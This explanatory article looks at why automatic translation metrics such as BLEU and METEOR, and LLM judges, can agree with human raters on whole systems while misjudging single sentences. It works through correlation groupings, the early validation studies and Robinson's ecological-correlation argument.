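# Why an automated grader can agree with human raters on average and still misjudge single items: BLEU, METEOR and language-model judges

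## What does it mean for an automated grader to agree with human raters?

Machine translation programs translate text from one language into another. Their developers change them constantly and need to know whether each change improved the translations. Bilingual readers can score the output, but that is slow and costs money each time. Since the early 2000s, developers have therefore done much of the day-to-day checking with metrics, which are automatic procedures that score a translation's quality. Two early and widely used metrics, BLEU and METEOR, are formulas that compare the words of the machine's translation with those of a human translation. More recently, developers have turned to LLM judges, which are large language models instructed to score a response or choose the better of two.

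A metric is useful only as far as its scores match the ones people would give. Scores can match in several senses, and a metric can succeed in one sense but fail in another. For example, it can rank ten translation programs in the same order as human raters do and still be nearly useless for finding the sentences that one of those programs got wrong.

### Segments, systems and human ratings

An evaluation starts with source texts divided into segments, usually sentences, which are each scored separately. Each translation program under evaluation, called a system, translates all the segments. Most metrics compare the system's translation of a segment with a reference translation, which is a human translation of the same segment.

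*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) gives two Chinese–English translations that human raters scored far apart but a metric named BEER scored almost equally. For the first, the reference was "rebuilding real trust will be hard, perhaps impossible" and the system produced "it is difficult, if not impossible, to re-establish real trust". The second source sentence is about how to use krav maga, a martial art, to protect oneself in a gun attack, and the system produced "how to use marcella to protect himself in a gun attack". Human raters put the first translation above average (0.55, on a scale where 0 is a rater's own average) and the second well below it (−0.85). BEER gave them 0.39 and 0.42, which put the second slightly ahead.

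For years, human raters usually scored machine translations on two five-point scales, which the Linguistic Data Consortium drew up for evaluation workshops at the US standards agency NIST. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) gives both in full. Adequacy is how much of the reference's meaning the translation expresses, from 1 (none) through little, much and most to 5 (all). Fluency is how good the language is, regardless of meaning, from 1 (incomprehensible) through disfluent, non-native and good to 5 (flawless English). In the paper's own evaluation, raters saw the source sentence, the reference and up to five systems' translations on one screen. One German sentence asked whether the US could sustain its occupation of Iraq without providing food and health care. One system's translation began "The United States can maintain its employment",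 which is perfectly fluent up to that point but is no longer about the occupation.

In practice, raters had trouble separating adequacy from fluency. Their scores on the two scales correlated so strongly that Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected the distinction might be false. Nobody had told the raters how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors should lower a score by a point, and many made up their own rules. The annual machine translation conference WMT, whose shared tests supply much of the evidence on metrics, later moved to a single score. From 2017 its main method was direct assessment, in which each rater moves a slider along a scale of about a hundred points. The organisers adjust for how strict each rater is, then average several raters' scores.

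### The score table

Human ratings on any scale fit in a table with one row per system and one column per segment. The metric's scores fill a second table of the same shape, and a study of the metric compares the two. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this layout for all kinds of generated text, including summaries, stories and dialogue. For a chatbot, the rows are models and the columns are prompts. Each cell holds one item, which is a single output and its score. These tables are usually much wider than they are tall, with a few to a few dozen systems and tens to thousands of inputs.

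Here is a small invented one, with the human score first and the metric's score second in each cell.

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| System B | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| System C | 5 / 7 | 6 / 6 | 7 / 5 | 6 / 6 |

Does this metric agree with the raters? The averages match exactly. Within each row, the metric has the order backwards.

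### Measures of agreement

To put a number on agreement one needs a statistic, and four are common enough to need defining. Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of scores follow a straight line. For scores x₁ … xₙ from the metric and y₁ … yₙ from people, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 (a perfect line sloping down) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect line sloping up). It doesn't depend on the scale of either set of scores, so a metric that scores from 0 to 1 can correlate perfectly with people who score from 1 to 5. For the same reason, r doesn't change if a metric scores every item too high by the same amount.

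Kendall's tau uses only the order. Take every pair of things that have scores, and count the pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau-b, a variant of Kendall's tau, corrects the denominator for ties. Pairwise accuracy is simpler. It is the share of pairs that the grader and the human raters put in the same order, C / (C + D), and researchers mostly apply it to pairs of systems. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers tau by about 0.056. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, still count Pearson, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy among the usual choices for comparing systems.

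Cohen's kappa is for verdicts that fall into categories, such as pass and fail. It asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the observed share of agreement and P(E) the share expected if each grader handed out verdicts at their usual rates without looking. The correction can be large. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on research work, two LLM judges gave pass or fail verdicts on the same 9,874 checklist items and agreed on 92.76% of them. But one judge passed 82% of the items and the other 88%, and at those rates two blind graders would agree about 74% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.9276 − 0.7444) / (1 − 0.7444), or 0.717. Some studies set the chance term differently. Callison-Burch and colleagues fixed it at one in five for their five-point scales, so their kappas are not strictly comparable with Cohen's.

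### Four correlations from one table

The choice of statistic matters less here than which cells go into it. There are four usual ways of grouping them:

- System-level correlation: average each row in both tables, then correlate the two lists of averages. There is one data point per system.
- Within-system correlation: take one row, correlate the metric's scores with the human scores across its segments, do the same for every other row, and average the results.
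- Within-item correlation: the same by columns. Take one segment, correlate across the systems that translated it, and average over segments.
- Pooled correlation: ignore rows and columns and correlate all the cells at once.

In the example, the human and metric averages are both 2 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so the system-level correlation is 1.

In system A's row, the human scores 1, 2, 3 deviate from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and the metric's scores 3, 2, 1 deviate by 1, 0 and −1. The products of the paired deviations add up to −2, and the squared deviations in each list add up to 2, so r is −2 / √(2 × 2) = −1. Rows B and C give the same result, so the within-system correlation is −1.

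The result reverses again when the scores are compared by column, one segment at a time. On segment 1 the raters gave the three systems 1, 3 and 5, and the metric gave them 3, 5 and 7. The metric's scores are all two points too high, but their order and spacing match the raters', so r is 1. On segment 2 the raters' and metric's scores are identical. On segment 3 the metric's scores are all two points too low, and r is again 1. The within-item correlation is therefore 1.

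The nine human scores average 4, and so do the nine metric scores. The products of the paired deviations from 4 sum to 18, and the squared deviations sum to 30 for each set of scores, so the pooled correlation is 18 / 30 = 0.6. Differences between systems add 24 to the sum of products, and the reversed order within the rows subtracts 6.

Switching to Kendall's tau changes little. Tau is 1, −1 and 1 for the first three groupings. Over the nine pooled cells, 23 pairs are in the same order, 9 are in opposite orders and 4 have a tie, which gives a tau-b of 0.41.

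All of this happens because the raters scored every system highest on segment 3 and lowest on segment 1, and the metric did the reverse. Its errors along each row are +2, 0 and −2, which cancel in the row's average. Each column has the same error throughout, so the errors also cancel when systems are compared on the same segment. They show up in full only when someone compares different outputs of one system.

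The example is contrived, and a perfect correlation over three systems would be weak evidence in a real study. Wei advises using at least five, the fewest with which a system-level correlation can reach statistical significance. But the choice of grouping also matters in real studies. In the 2024 study, Gao and colleagues scored 32 metrics on six sets of human ratings and ranked the metrics by twelve measures, one for each combination of the four groupings and three correlation coefficients. No two measures gave the same ranking, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed.

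Papers use different names for these groupings. "Segment-level" can refer to any of the last three; WMT reported all three under that heading in 2022, but only one of them in 2021 and in 2023. Gao and colleagues use "item level" for the within-system correlation as defined here, and "input level" for the within-item one. To interpret a segment-level correlation of 0.4, for example, readers need to know how the paper grouped the scores.

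### Which number for which decision

Someone choosing between two translation systems, or deciding whether a change to a system helped, needs to know the system-level correlation. Wei points out that researchers mostly use metrics this way, comparing a system's overall score with a baseline's or using it to choose a design. Mistakes on single sentences don't affect these comparisons as long as they cancel out in the averages.

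A company that runs one system and wants to send its worst translations to a human editor needs to know the metric's within-system correlation. If it relied on the metric in the example, it would send the editor the best of the three sentences. Anyone who uses a grader to find a single chatbot's bad answers also needs to know the within-system correlation.

The within-item correlation is the relevant measure for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, as when a developer has a model write four replies and shows the user only the one with the highest score. The example metric would give the best answer the highest score every time.

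The pooled correlation bears on a different decision from these three, namely whether the higher-scored of any two outputs in the table is really the better one. That matters if a single pass mark is to apply to all systems and all prompts. The pooled correlation can also be respectable when the grader ignores the output. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, examined a metric that was deliberately given only the source text, not the translation, so its scores could reflect only how hard each text was to translate. On English–German data from WMT's 2024 test, its pooled correlation with human scores was 0.262, which ranked it 13th of 26 metrics. Its within-item correlation was 0, since it gave every translation of a segment the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, likewise warns users of LLM judges that a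 decent pooled correlation does not show that the judge can identify the best answer to a given prompt.

The toy table shows that the four numbers can differ, but it does not explain why they would differ in practice, and in the same direction, as they did for METEOR. METEOR ranked whole systems much as people did, but its scores for single sentences correlated only weakly with human scores. The table also leaves open whether this difference carries over to LLM judges, which work nothing like a word-matching formula but are also tested on both single items and whole systems. For instance, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured five LLM judges by Cohen's kappa on single verdicts and by Kendall's tau on the ranking of whole systems.

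## What did the BLEU and METEOR studies measure?

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced a word-matching metric for scoring a whole test set of several hundred sentences. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) introduced another, intended to work on single sentences as well. The two studies report different kinds of correlation because of these different aims, and partly because of the metrics' formulas.

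### How BLEU scores a translation

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the n-gram precision, pₙ, which is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Single-word matches reflect adequacy, and longer matches reflect fluency.

Plain counting would be easy to exploit. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and a program outputs "the" seven times, all seven words count as matches. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision is 2/7. If there are several references, the limit is the highest number of times the n-gram occurs in any one of them.

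Precision alone also favours very short output. The usual remedy is to add recall, the share of the reference's words that the translation reproduces. But Papineni and colleagues wanted to use several references at once, and a good translation picks one of their wordings instead of reproducing them all. They multiplied by a brevity penalty instead. With c for the length of the translation and r for the length of the reference (the closest in length, if there are several),

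BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. The IBM team chose the geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows, and because it correlated slightly better with human scores than an ordinary average did.

In this example, the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience", which has seven words. Output A is "the president spoke to the audience", and output B is "the president addressed the audience".

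| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Two-word runs matched | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Three-word runs matched | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Four-word runs matched | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.846 | 0.670 |
| BLEU | 0.51 | 0 |

Both outputs drop "then" and otherwise keep the meaning. B gets zero because one synonym in the middle of a short sentence breaks every three-word run, and a single zero in a geometric mean makes the whole score zero.

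### How METEOR scores a translation

METEOR starts by pairing each word of the output with at most one word of the reference. It pairs identical words first, then words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), then words listed as synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database. If several sets of pairs match the same number of words, METEOR uses the one with the fewest crossings, so that word order differs as little as possible.

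If m words have a partner, precision P is m divided by the length of the output, and recall R is m divided by the length of the reference. METEOR combines them as

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

This puts most of the weight on recall. A translation with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.53, while one with perfect recall and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.91.

Word order enters through a penalty. METEOR groups the paired words into the fewest possible chunks, where a chunk is a run of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Then

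Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / m)³

Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

All six words of output A match words in the reference, so P is 1, R is 6/7 and Fmean is 0.870. The matches form two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience", so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or 0.019, and A's score is 0.85. In output B, four words match exactly, so P is 4/5, R is 4/7 and Fmean is 0.588. These matches also form two chunks, so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/4)³, or 0.063, and B's score is 0.55. If the synonym stage also matches "addressed" with "spoke", B's score rises to about 0.66.

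These calculations count "the" and "to" as matches, as Banerjee and Lavie do in their example with output A. But in their experiments the exact-match stage skipped a list of common function words, so real scores could differ somewhat.

### Zero scores, smoothing and pooled counts

Output B is not an isolated case. Coughlin notes in *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (2003) that even a three-word translation identical to its reference gets a BLEU score of zero, because it contains no four-word sequence.

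The IBM team knew about the zeros but expected them to be extremely rare in practice, because BLEU pools counts over the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores. For each n-gram length, it divides the total clipped matches by the total n-grams in the output. The brevity penalty also uses total lengths, because a separate penalty for each sentence would punish small deviations in short sentences harshly. If outputs A and B form a two-sentence test set, the pooled precisions are 10/11, 6/9, 2/7 and 1/5, the outputs total 11 words against 14 in the references, and BLEU is 0.33. Averaging the two sentence scores would give 0.26. B's lack of matching three-word runs lowers the pooled score, but its shorter matches still count.

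Papineni and colleagues did not expect BLEU's scores for single sentences to be right. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower on longer n-grams if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They thought this did no harm when comparing systems, because BLEU treats all systems alike and such losses cancel out over a large test set. This reasoning applies only to averages, so it doesn't help anyone who needs a score for one sentence.

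The usual fix is to smooth the counts. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, added one to the number of matches and to the number of n-grams for every n above 1. This gives output B precisions of 4/5, 3/5, 1/4 and 1/3 and a score of 0.30. NIST's official script instead replaces the first zero match count with 1/2 and the next with 1/4, which gives B a score of 0.20. Replacing each zero count with 0.1 gives 0.11. The smoothing method can thus greatly change the score of a single sentence, though it hardly matters for a large test set.

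In *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, Chen and Cherry (2014) tested seven smoothing methods on data from the 2012 and 2013 WMT conferences. They took pairs of translations of the same segment and checked whether BLEU gave the higher score to the one that people preferred. For translation into English, Kendall's tau was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. The best method raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 58% to 62%. For translation out of English, tau rose from 0.119 to at most 0.187. Removing zeros therefore improved BLEU's agreement with people, but most of the disagreement remained.

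A system's score can also be the average of its smoothed sentence scores, rather than a score computed from pooled counts. Pooling gives long sentences more weight, while a plain average counts every sentence equally. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, urge researchers to stop pooling. They used systems from WMT's 2023 test in three language pairs with MQM ratings, which are detailed ratings by experts. The mean system-level correlation with these ratings was 0.776 for averaged sentence scores and 0.425 for pooled BLEU.

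That difference is too large to accept without question. The same study drew 1,000 random resamples of each test set, computed pooled BLEU on each and averaged the results. These averages also come from pooled counts, yet they correlated with the human ratings at 0.762. A pooled score for a test set should be almost the same as the average over its resamples, but across 492 system outputs the two correlated at only 0.53. The pooled scores for full test sets also behaved much like scores for one sentence. A mistake in computing them would explain this better than pooling itself would. Chen and Cherry had found a much smaller advantage for averages weighted by sentence length. For translation into English, these averages had a Pearson correlation of about 0.76, against 0.720 for pooled BLEU, and the rank correlation did not change.

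### The first tests of BLEU

BLEU's reputation was initially based on five data points, one for each of the "systems" in the IBM team's study. Three were commercial programs and two were people, one a native English speaker and the other a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. Each translated about 500 Chinese sentences from 40 news stories into English. Twenty raters scored all five translations of 50 of these sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. Ten were native English speakers, who judged only how readable and fluent the English was. The other ten were native Chinese speakers living in the United States, who could also compare the English with the source.

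With two references per sentence, the three programs got BLEU scores of 0.053, 0.083 and 0.093, and the two human translators got 0.193 and 0.257. The system-level correlation was 0.96 with the bilingual group's ratings and higher, at 0.99, with those of the English speakers, who did not consider whether the translations were accurate.

Papineni explains in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that human translators and programs were mixed to test BLEU across the whole range of quality, and reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 for translations from Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish. But a wide range also makes a high correlation easier to reach. A rule that gave every program 0 and every human translator 1 would correlate at 0.95 with BLEU's own five scores in the Chinese test. BLEU mainly had to score the human translators above the programs of 2002. It also put the three programs in the raters'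 order, including two that the English speakers separated by only 0.114 points.

The correlations were lower when the comparison left out human translators. For eight programs in NIST's 2003 Chinese–English evaluation, Lin and Och found correlations of 0.77 with adequacy and 0.86 with fluency. The narrower range of quality may not be the only cause, because the texts and raters had also changed. Lin and Och also warned that a high correlation on whole test sets might not hold for individual sentences, which many researchers cared about.

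Turian, Shen and Melamed, in *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation* (2003), had already given a practical reason to want reliable scores for single sentences. A developer who changes a translation program wants to know why its translations got better or worse, and the quickest way to find out is to read the sentences whose scores changed most. If the metric is reliable only over a large test set, those sentences may not help explain the change.

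To see how reliability depends on text length, they drew random sets of 1 to 50 sentences from the output of ten Chinese–English and six Arabic–English systems. For each set, they ranked the systems by metric score and by human score, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For sets of one sentence, this is a within-item correlation. Agreement on short sets was low for BLEU and for every other metric they tried. On the Chinese data, a simple measure based on single-word matches did better than BLEU, partly because none of the systems handled English syntax well enough for word order to distinguish them.

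The human scores were themselves unreliable. Two of the judges rated the same 227 sentences for adequacy, and their ratings correlated at 0.019. In some cases a metric agreed with a judge better than another judge did. Turian and colleagues still concluded that metrics were "even less reliable" than human evaluation and far from able to replace it, but not all of their comparisons support so strong a conclusion.

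Coughlin, at Microsoft Research, reached a much more favourable conclusion in the same year, using more ratings and asking a different question. Over two years, between four and seven raters at a time had scored translations from 1 to 4 in 124 evaluations, mostly of 250 sentences each. These covered seven sets of language pairs and texts, nearly all computer manuals and support documents. Across the 124 evaluations, BLEU correlated with the average human scores at 0.811, but the evaluations used different sentences, and BLEU could make only coarse distinctions between them.

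BLEU did far better when two systems had translated the same sentences. It picked the system that the raters preferred in 59 of 62 such pairs, or 95%. In two of the three misses, the systems' average human scores differed by less than 0.01 points. A developer choosing between two versions of a program can learn more from this result than from a correlation over five or eight systems.

Another correlation in the study, 0.993, is harder to interpret. To get test sets that ranged from very bad to very good, Coughlin regrouped the sentences by their single-word match scores and then compared BLEU with the raters on each group of more than 500 sentences. Single-word matching is part of BLEU, so the groups differed in something that BLEU measures. The raters' task may also have raised the correlation. They saw one reference and no context, lacked expertise in the subject, and rarely gave full marks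 to a translation that differed from the reference. Coughlin suspected that they were matching words much as BLEU does. Even so, Coughlin says that people can tell accurately whether an individual sentence is well translated and that the metrics could not.

### METEOR on systems and on sentences

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on both whole systems and single sentences. Their data came from a 2003 evaluation run under a US defence research programme, in which seven systems translated 920 Chinese sentences and six systems translated 664 Arabic sentences. Each sentence had four reference translations. Two judges rated every system translation for adequacy and fluency on five-point scales, and its human score was the average of the four ratings.

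The METEOR paper reports system-level correlation for the Chinese data only and, for single sentences, within-system correlation for both languages. It also reports results for METEOR's separate components and for F1, which weights precision and recall equally.

| Score | System-level r, Chinese | Average within-system r, Chinese | Average within-system r, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.817 | not reported | not reported |
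| NIST (a variant of BLEU) | 0.892 | not reported | not reported |
| Precision | 0.752 | 0.286 | 0.287 |
| Recall | 0.941 | 0.320 | 0.334 |
| F1 | 0.948 | not reported | not reported |
| Fmean | 0.952 | 0.327 | 0.340 |
| METEOR | 0.964 | 0.331 | 0.347 |

METEOR's scores for single sentences correlated weakly with human scores on every system. The correlation ranged from 0.278 to 0.385 across the seven Chinese–English systems and from 0.278 to 0.399 across the six Arabic–English ones. Using the full metric instead of precision alone raised the system-level correlation from 0.752 to 0.964, but on the same data it raised the sentence-level correlation within each system only from 0.286 to 0.331 on average. A correlation of 0.331 means that a straight-line prediction from METEOR's scores accounts for about 11% of the variance in the human scores.

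Looser word matching helped METEOR a little. With exact matches alone, it reached 0.293 on Chinese and 0.312 on Arabic. Adding a stemmer raised these to 0.318 and 0.329, while a different stemmer, which used WordNet's base forms, gave 0.312 and 0.330. The final version, which also matched synonyms, reached 0.331 and 0.347.

On the Chinese data, METEOR's correlation with the judges' raw ratings was 0.964 for whole systems and 0.331 for sentences. The sentence figure was 0.365 after another group normalised the ratings to adjust for judges who use the scale differently. Summaries of METEOR often compare 0.964 with 0.403 instead, which slightly understates the gap between systems and sentences. Both numbers are in the METEOR paper, but 0.403 is the sentence correlation for the Arabic data with normalised ratings.

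How firm is the system-level side of that comparison? Seven systems are few, and a confidence interval shows how little they pin down. The standard method transforms r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n data points. With seven systems that is 0.5. BLEU's 0.817 becomes a z of 1.148, the 95% limits lie 0.98 to either side, and turning them back into correlations gives an interval from about 0.17 to 0.97. For METEOR's 0.964 the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.99. The two overlap a good deal. Since both metrics scored the same seven systems, overlap by itself does not prove that METEOR's lead was chance, but the data are thin support for a ranking of the two metrics. IBM's five systems establish even less: the interval around the bilingual group's 0.96 starts at about 0.51.

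The sentence-level correlations are based on much more data than the system-level ones. For a single system with 920 sentences and a correlation of 0.331, the confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.39, well below 0.77, the lower limit for METEOR's system-level correlation. Having only seven systems therefore doesn't explain the gap between METEOR's system-level and sentence-level correlations.

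Banerjee and Lavie's study cannot show a gap between system-level and sentence-level agreement for BLEU, because it gives no sentence-level figure for that measure. They considered the comparison unfair, since BLEU's designers had meant it for whole test sets. Kulesza and Shieber (2004), in *A Learning Approach to Improving Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, give a sentence-level figure from other data. On 633 Chinese–English translations by one system, BLEU with three references correlated with human scores at 0.25, while a second human judge reached 0.46. Three other word-matching measures did about as badly, at 0.28 to 0.29. A classifier they had trained to tell human from machine translations reached 0.38. The wide interval around BLEU's system-level correlation of 0.817, which was based on seven systems, includes 0.25, so those systems alone would not rule out equally poor performance at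 both levels. Coughlin's 59 correct choices out of 62 make that very unlikely.

METEOR's sentence-level correlation also varied with the data. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, adjusted the formula's weights, which had been set by hand, and tested the result on Arabic–English translations from 2004. With the old weights, the average within-system correlation on these translations was already 0.570 against normalised ratings, compared with 0.403 on the 2003 Arabic data. The new weights raised it only to between 0.573 and 0.582. The test was small, with 347 judgments across five systems. But changing the test data raised the correlation far more than changing the weights did, so neither 0.33 nor 0.40 is a fixed property of METEOR.

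## Why does averaging raise the correlation?

Averaging cancels out a metric's mistakes on single sentences, which is the usual explanation and the one Papineni and colleagues gave for BLEU. That explanation is incomplete because averaging also removes, at the same rate, whatever the metric got right about single sentences. This leaves the difference in quality between whole systems, which a metric can track well or badly regardless of how it does on single sentences.

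### Splitting each score into two parts

A human score is the sum A + U, where A is the system's long-run average and U is how far a sentence's score lies above or below it. The metric's score is likewise B + V. In the invented table of three systems and three segments, A and B agree perfectly, while U and V are exact opposites.

If U and V are related in the same way in every system, corr(U,V) is the within-system correlation, which was about 0.33 for METEOR on Chinese.

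Now average n sentences per system. A and B are the same for every sentence of a system, so averaging leaves them alone, but it shrinks the deviations. If these are independent from one sentence to the next, the average of n human deviations has a variance of var U / n, and the average of n metric deviations has a variance of var V / n. The covariance shrinks too. Multiplying the two averages gives n² products of a human deviation and a metric deviation, divided by n². Only the n products that pair deviations on the same sentence contribute any covariance, so cov(U,V) / n is left. The correlation between the systems' averages is therefore

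r(n) = [cov(A,B) + cov(U,V)/n] / √[(var A + var U/n)(var B + var V/n)]

With n = 1 this is the pooled correlation. As n grows, every term divided by n fades away and r(n) approaches corr(A,B).

For a worked example, let var U and var V be 1 and let var A and var B be 0.04. A typical sentence then lies about 1 point from its system's average, but a typical system lies only 0.2 points from the average of all systems. Let corr(A,B) be 0.97 and corr(U,V) be 0.33. These are illustrative values, not estimates from METEOR's data. The covariance of A and B is 0.97 × 0.04, or 0.0388, so for 100 sentences

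r(100) = (0.0388 + 0.0033) / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.84

The first row of the table below gives the result for other numbers of sentences. The remaining rows use different values for one or both correlations, with the same variances.

| corr(A,B) | corr(U,V) | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
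| 0.97 | −1 | −0.92 | −0.44 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

With 920 sentences per system, a metric whose sentence scores are pure noise within each system reaches a system-level correlation of 0.94, almost the same as one with a within-system correlation of 0.33. Even a metric that ranks every system's sentences backwards reaches 0.92. Someone who saw only the system-level figures could not tell these three metrics apart. In the last two rows, the metric misjudges whole systems, and averaging over more sentences does not help. A metric that agrees strongly with human raters on sentences but poorly on systems is much better on single items than on averages.

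Because the variances in this example are the same for people and metric, the formula reduces to a weighted average:

r(n) = [n × corr(A,B) + 25 × corr(U,V)] / (n + 25)

The 25 is var U divided by var A. At 25 sentences the two correlations count equally, and beyond that corr(A,B) counts for more. How quickly its share grows depends on how different the systems are. If the typical distance between systems were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the 25 would become 100, and r(920) would drop from 0.95 to 0.91. So comparing systems of similar quality takes more sentences, even if the metric is no worse.

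The formula also shows when averaging does not raise the correlation. Suppose we divide one system's 920 sentences at random into 92 groups of ten and correlate the groups' average metric scores with their average human scores. All the groups have the same A and B, so only the deviations vary. Averaging ten sentences divides the deviations' covariance and both variances by ten, so the correlation stays at 0.33. Averaging raises the correlation only if the groups differ by more than chance and the metric's scores reflect that difference.

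### How a metric can be right about systems and wrong about sentences

A metric can rank systems well but rank individual sentences poorly. Wei reports this pattern for BLEU in translation into English at WMT, with correlations above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for segments, and attributes it to the kind of output a metric can identify. For instance, a metric might be good at penalising bad translations but unable to distinguish average ones from good ones.

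Wei's data suggest a different weakness in BLEU itself, which has trouble telling bad translations from average ones. Wei sorted Chinese–English translations from the 2017 test into thirds by human score and compared their sentence-level BLEU scores. The scores of the bad and average thirds overlapped heavily, while those of the good third stood out. A translation that shares most of its word sequences with the reference is nearly a copy of it, so it is nearly always good. When fewer sequences match, the score means little. One translation about the closure of two factories had an above-average human score of 0.355 but a BLEU score of only 0.066, because it paraphrased the reference. Another, for a sentence that just meant "Lanzmann wrote", left the name in Chinese characters. Raters gave it −1.245, far below average, but its BLEU score was 0.707.

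If better systems produce near-copies of the reference more often, their average BLEU scores will be higher, so B will rise with A. Most single sentences are not near-copies, and for those V is only weakly related to U. Wei's explanation is therefore consistent with the formula and gives a reason why corr(A,B) can be high while corr(U,V) is low.

### Robinson on correlations between group averages

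Sociologists faced the same problem long before machine translation metrics existed. They often had figures for districts or states but not for individual residents, so they used correlations between areas to draw conclusions about individuals. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) tested this practice on data from the 1930 US census.

Among people aged ten and over, about 16% of Black Americans and 3% of white Americans were illiterate. Most people in both groups could read, so the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203 for individuals. When Robinson correlated the percentage of Black residents with the percentage of illiterate residents, he got 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions.

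For place of birth, averaging reversed the sign of the correlation. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the United States. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 for individuals, but −0.526 across states and −0.619 across divisions. Parts of the country with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, although immigrants themselves were more often illiterate.

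Robinson's equation for how the levels are related can be rearranged as

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

where r is the correlation over all individuals, r_e the correlation between areas and r_w the average correlation within areas. η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of each variable's variance that lie between areas. With sentences in place of people and systems in place of areas, this is the formula for r(n) at n = 1. In the worked example 3.8% of the variance in both scores lies between systems, and 0.038 × 0.97 + 0.962 × 0.33 gives the same 0.35 as before. A pooled correlation therefore contains hardly any information about agreement on systems when the systems are close together.

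Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. By the same reasoning, METEOR's high correlation across systems is not evidence that its scores for single sentences are good. However, the rise from 0.773 to 0.946 when states are merged into divisions has a different cause from the rise along a row of the table. States already contain so many people that the individual deviations have averaged out, so merging them raises the correlation by creating new groups with a different A and B. Adding sentences to a test set keeps the same groups and measures them more precisely.

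Robinson also thought that correlations between group averages would nearly always be larger than correlations between individuals. A positive correlation shrinks under grouping only if the correlation within groups exceeds the correlation over all individuals, and Robinson wrote that all the available evidence was against this. That may be a safe assumption about people grouped by where they live, but there is no reason for it to hold for graders. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show how easily a grader can agree with human raters within groups but not between them. Adding a different constant to each group's scores preserves the order within every group but can move the group averages to any values, so the averages can be wrong by any amount even when agreement within groups is perfect.

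Lyu and Thompson also found a case of this kind in real data. Workers had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, and the study compared these ratings with LLM judges' scores. One judge, a model with extra training for the job, first scored each response separately. Its scores correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.214 for single responses and 0.254 for occupation averages. When it scored about five responses to a task together, with some worked examples in the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.263 for single responses but fell to 0.087 for occupation averages. Both correlations changed in the same directions on a second set of tasks and workers, under criteria fixed in advance.

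The likely reason is that the judge saw the responses side by side and came close to ranking them. A rank gives the best of five poor responses the same score as the best of five excellent ones. Differences between occupations accounted for 7.8% of the variance in the judge's scores, down from 20.7%. The evidence is limited to one judge, and several parts of its instructions changed at once. Each response also had only one worker's rating, and the occupation averages were so unreliable that even a perfect judge would have correlated weakly with them. Still, agreement was better on items than on averages, as in the last row of the table.

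### Experiments with growing groups

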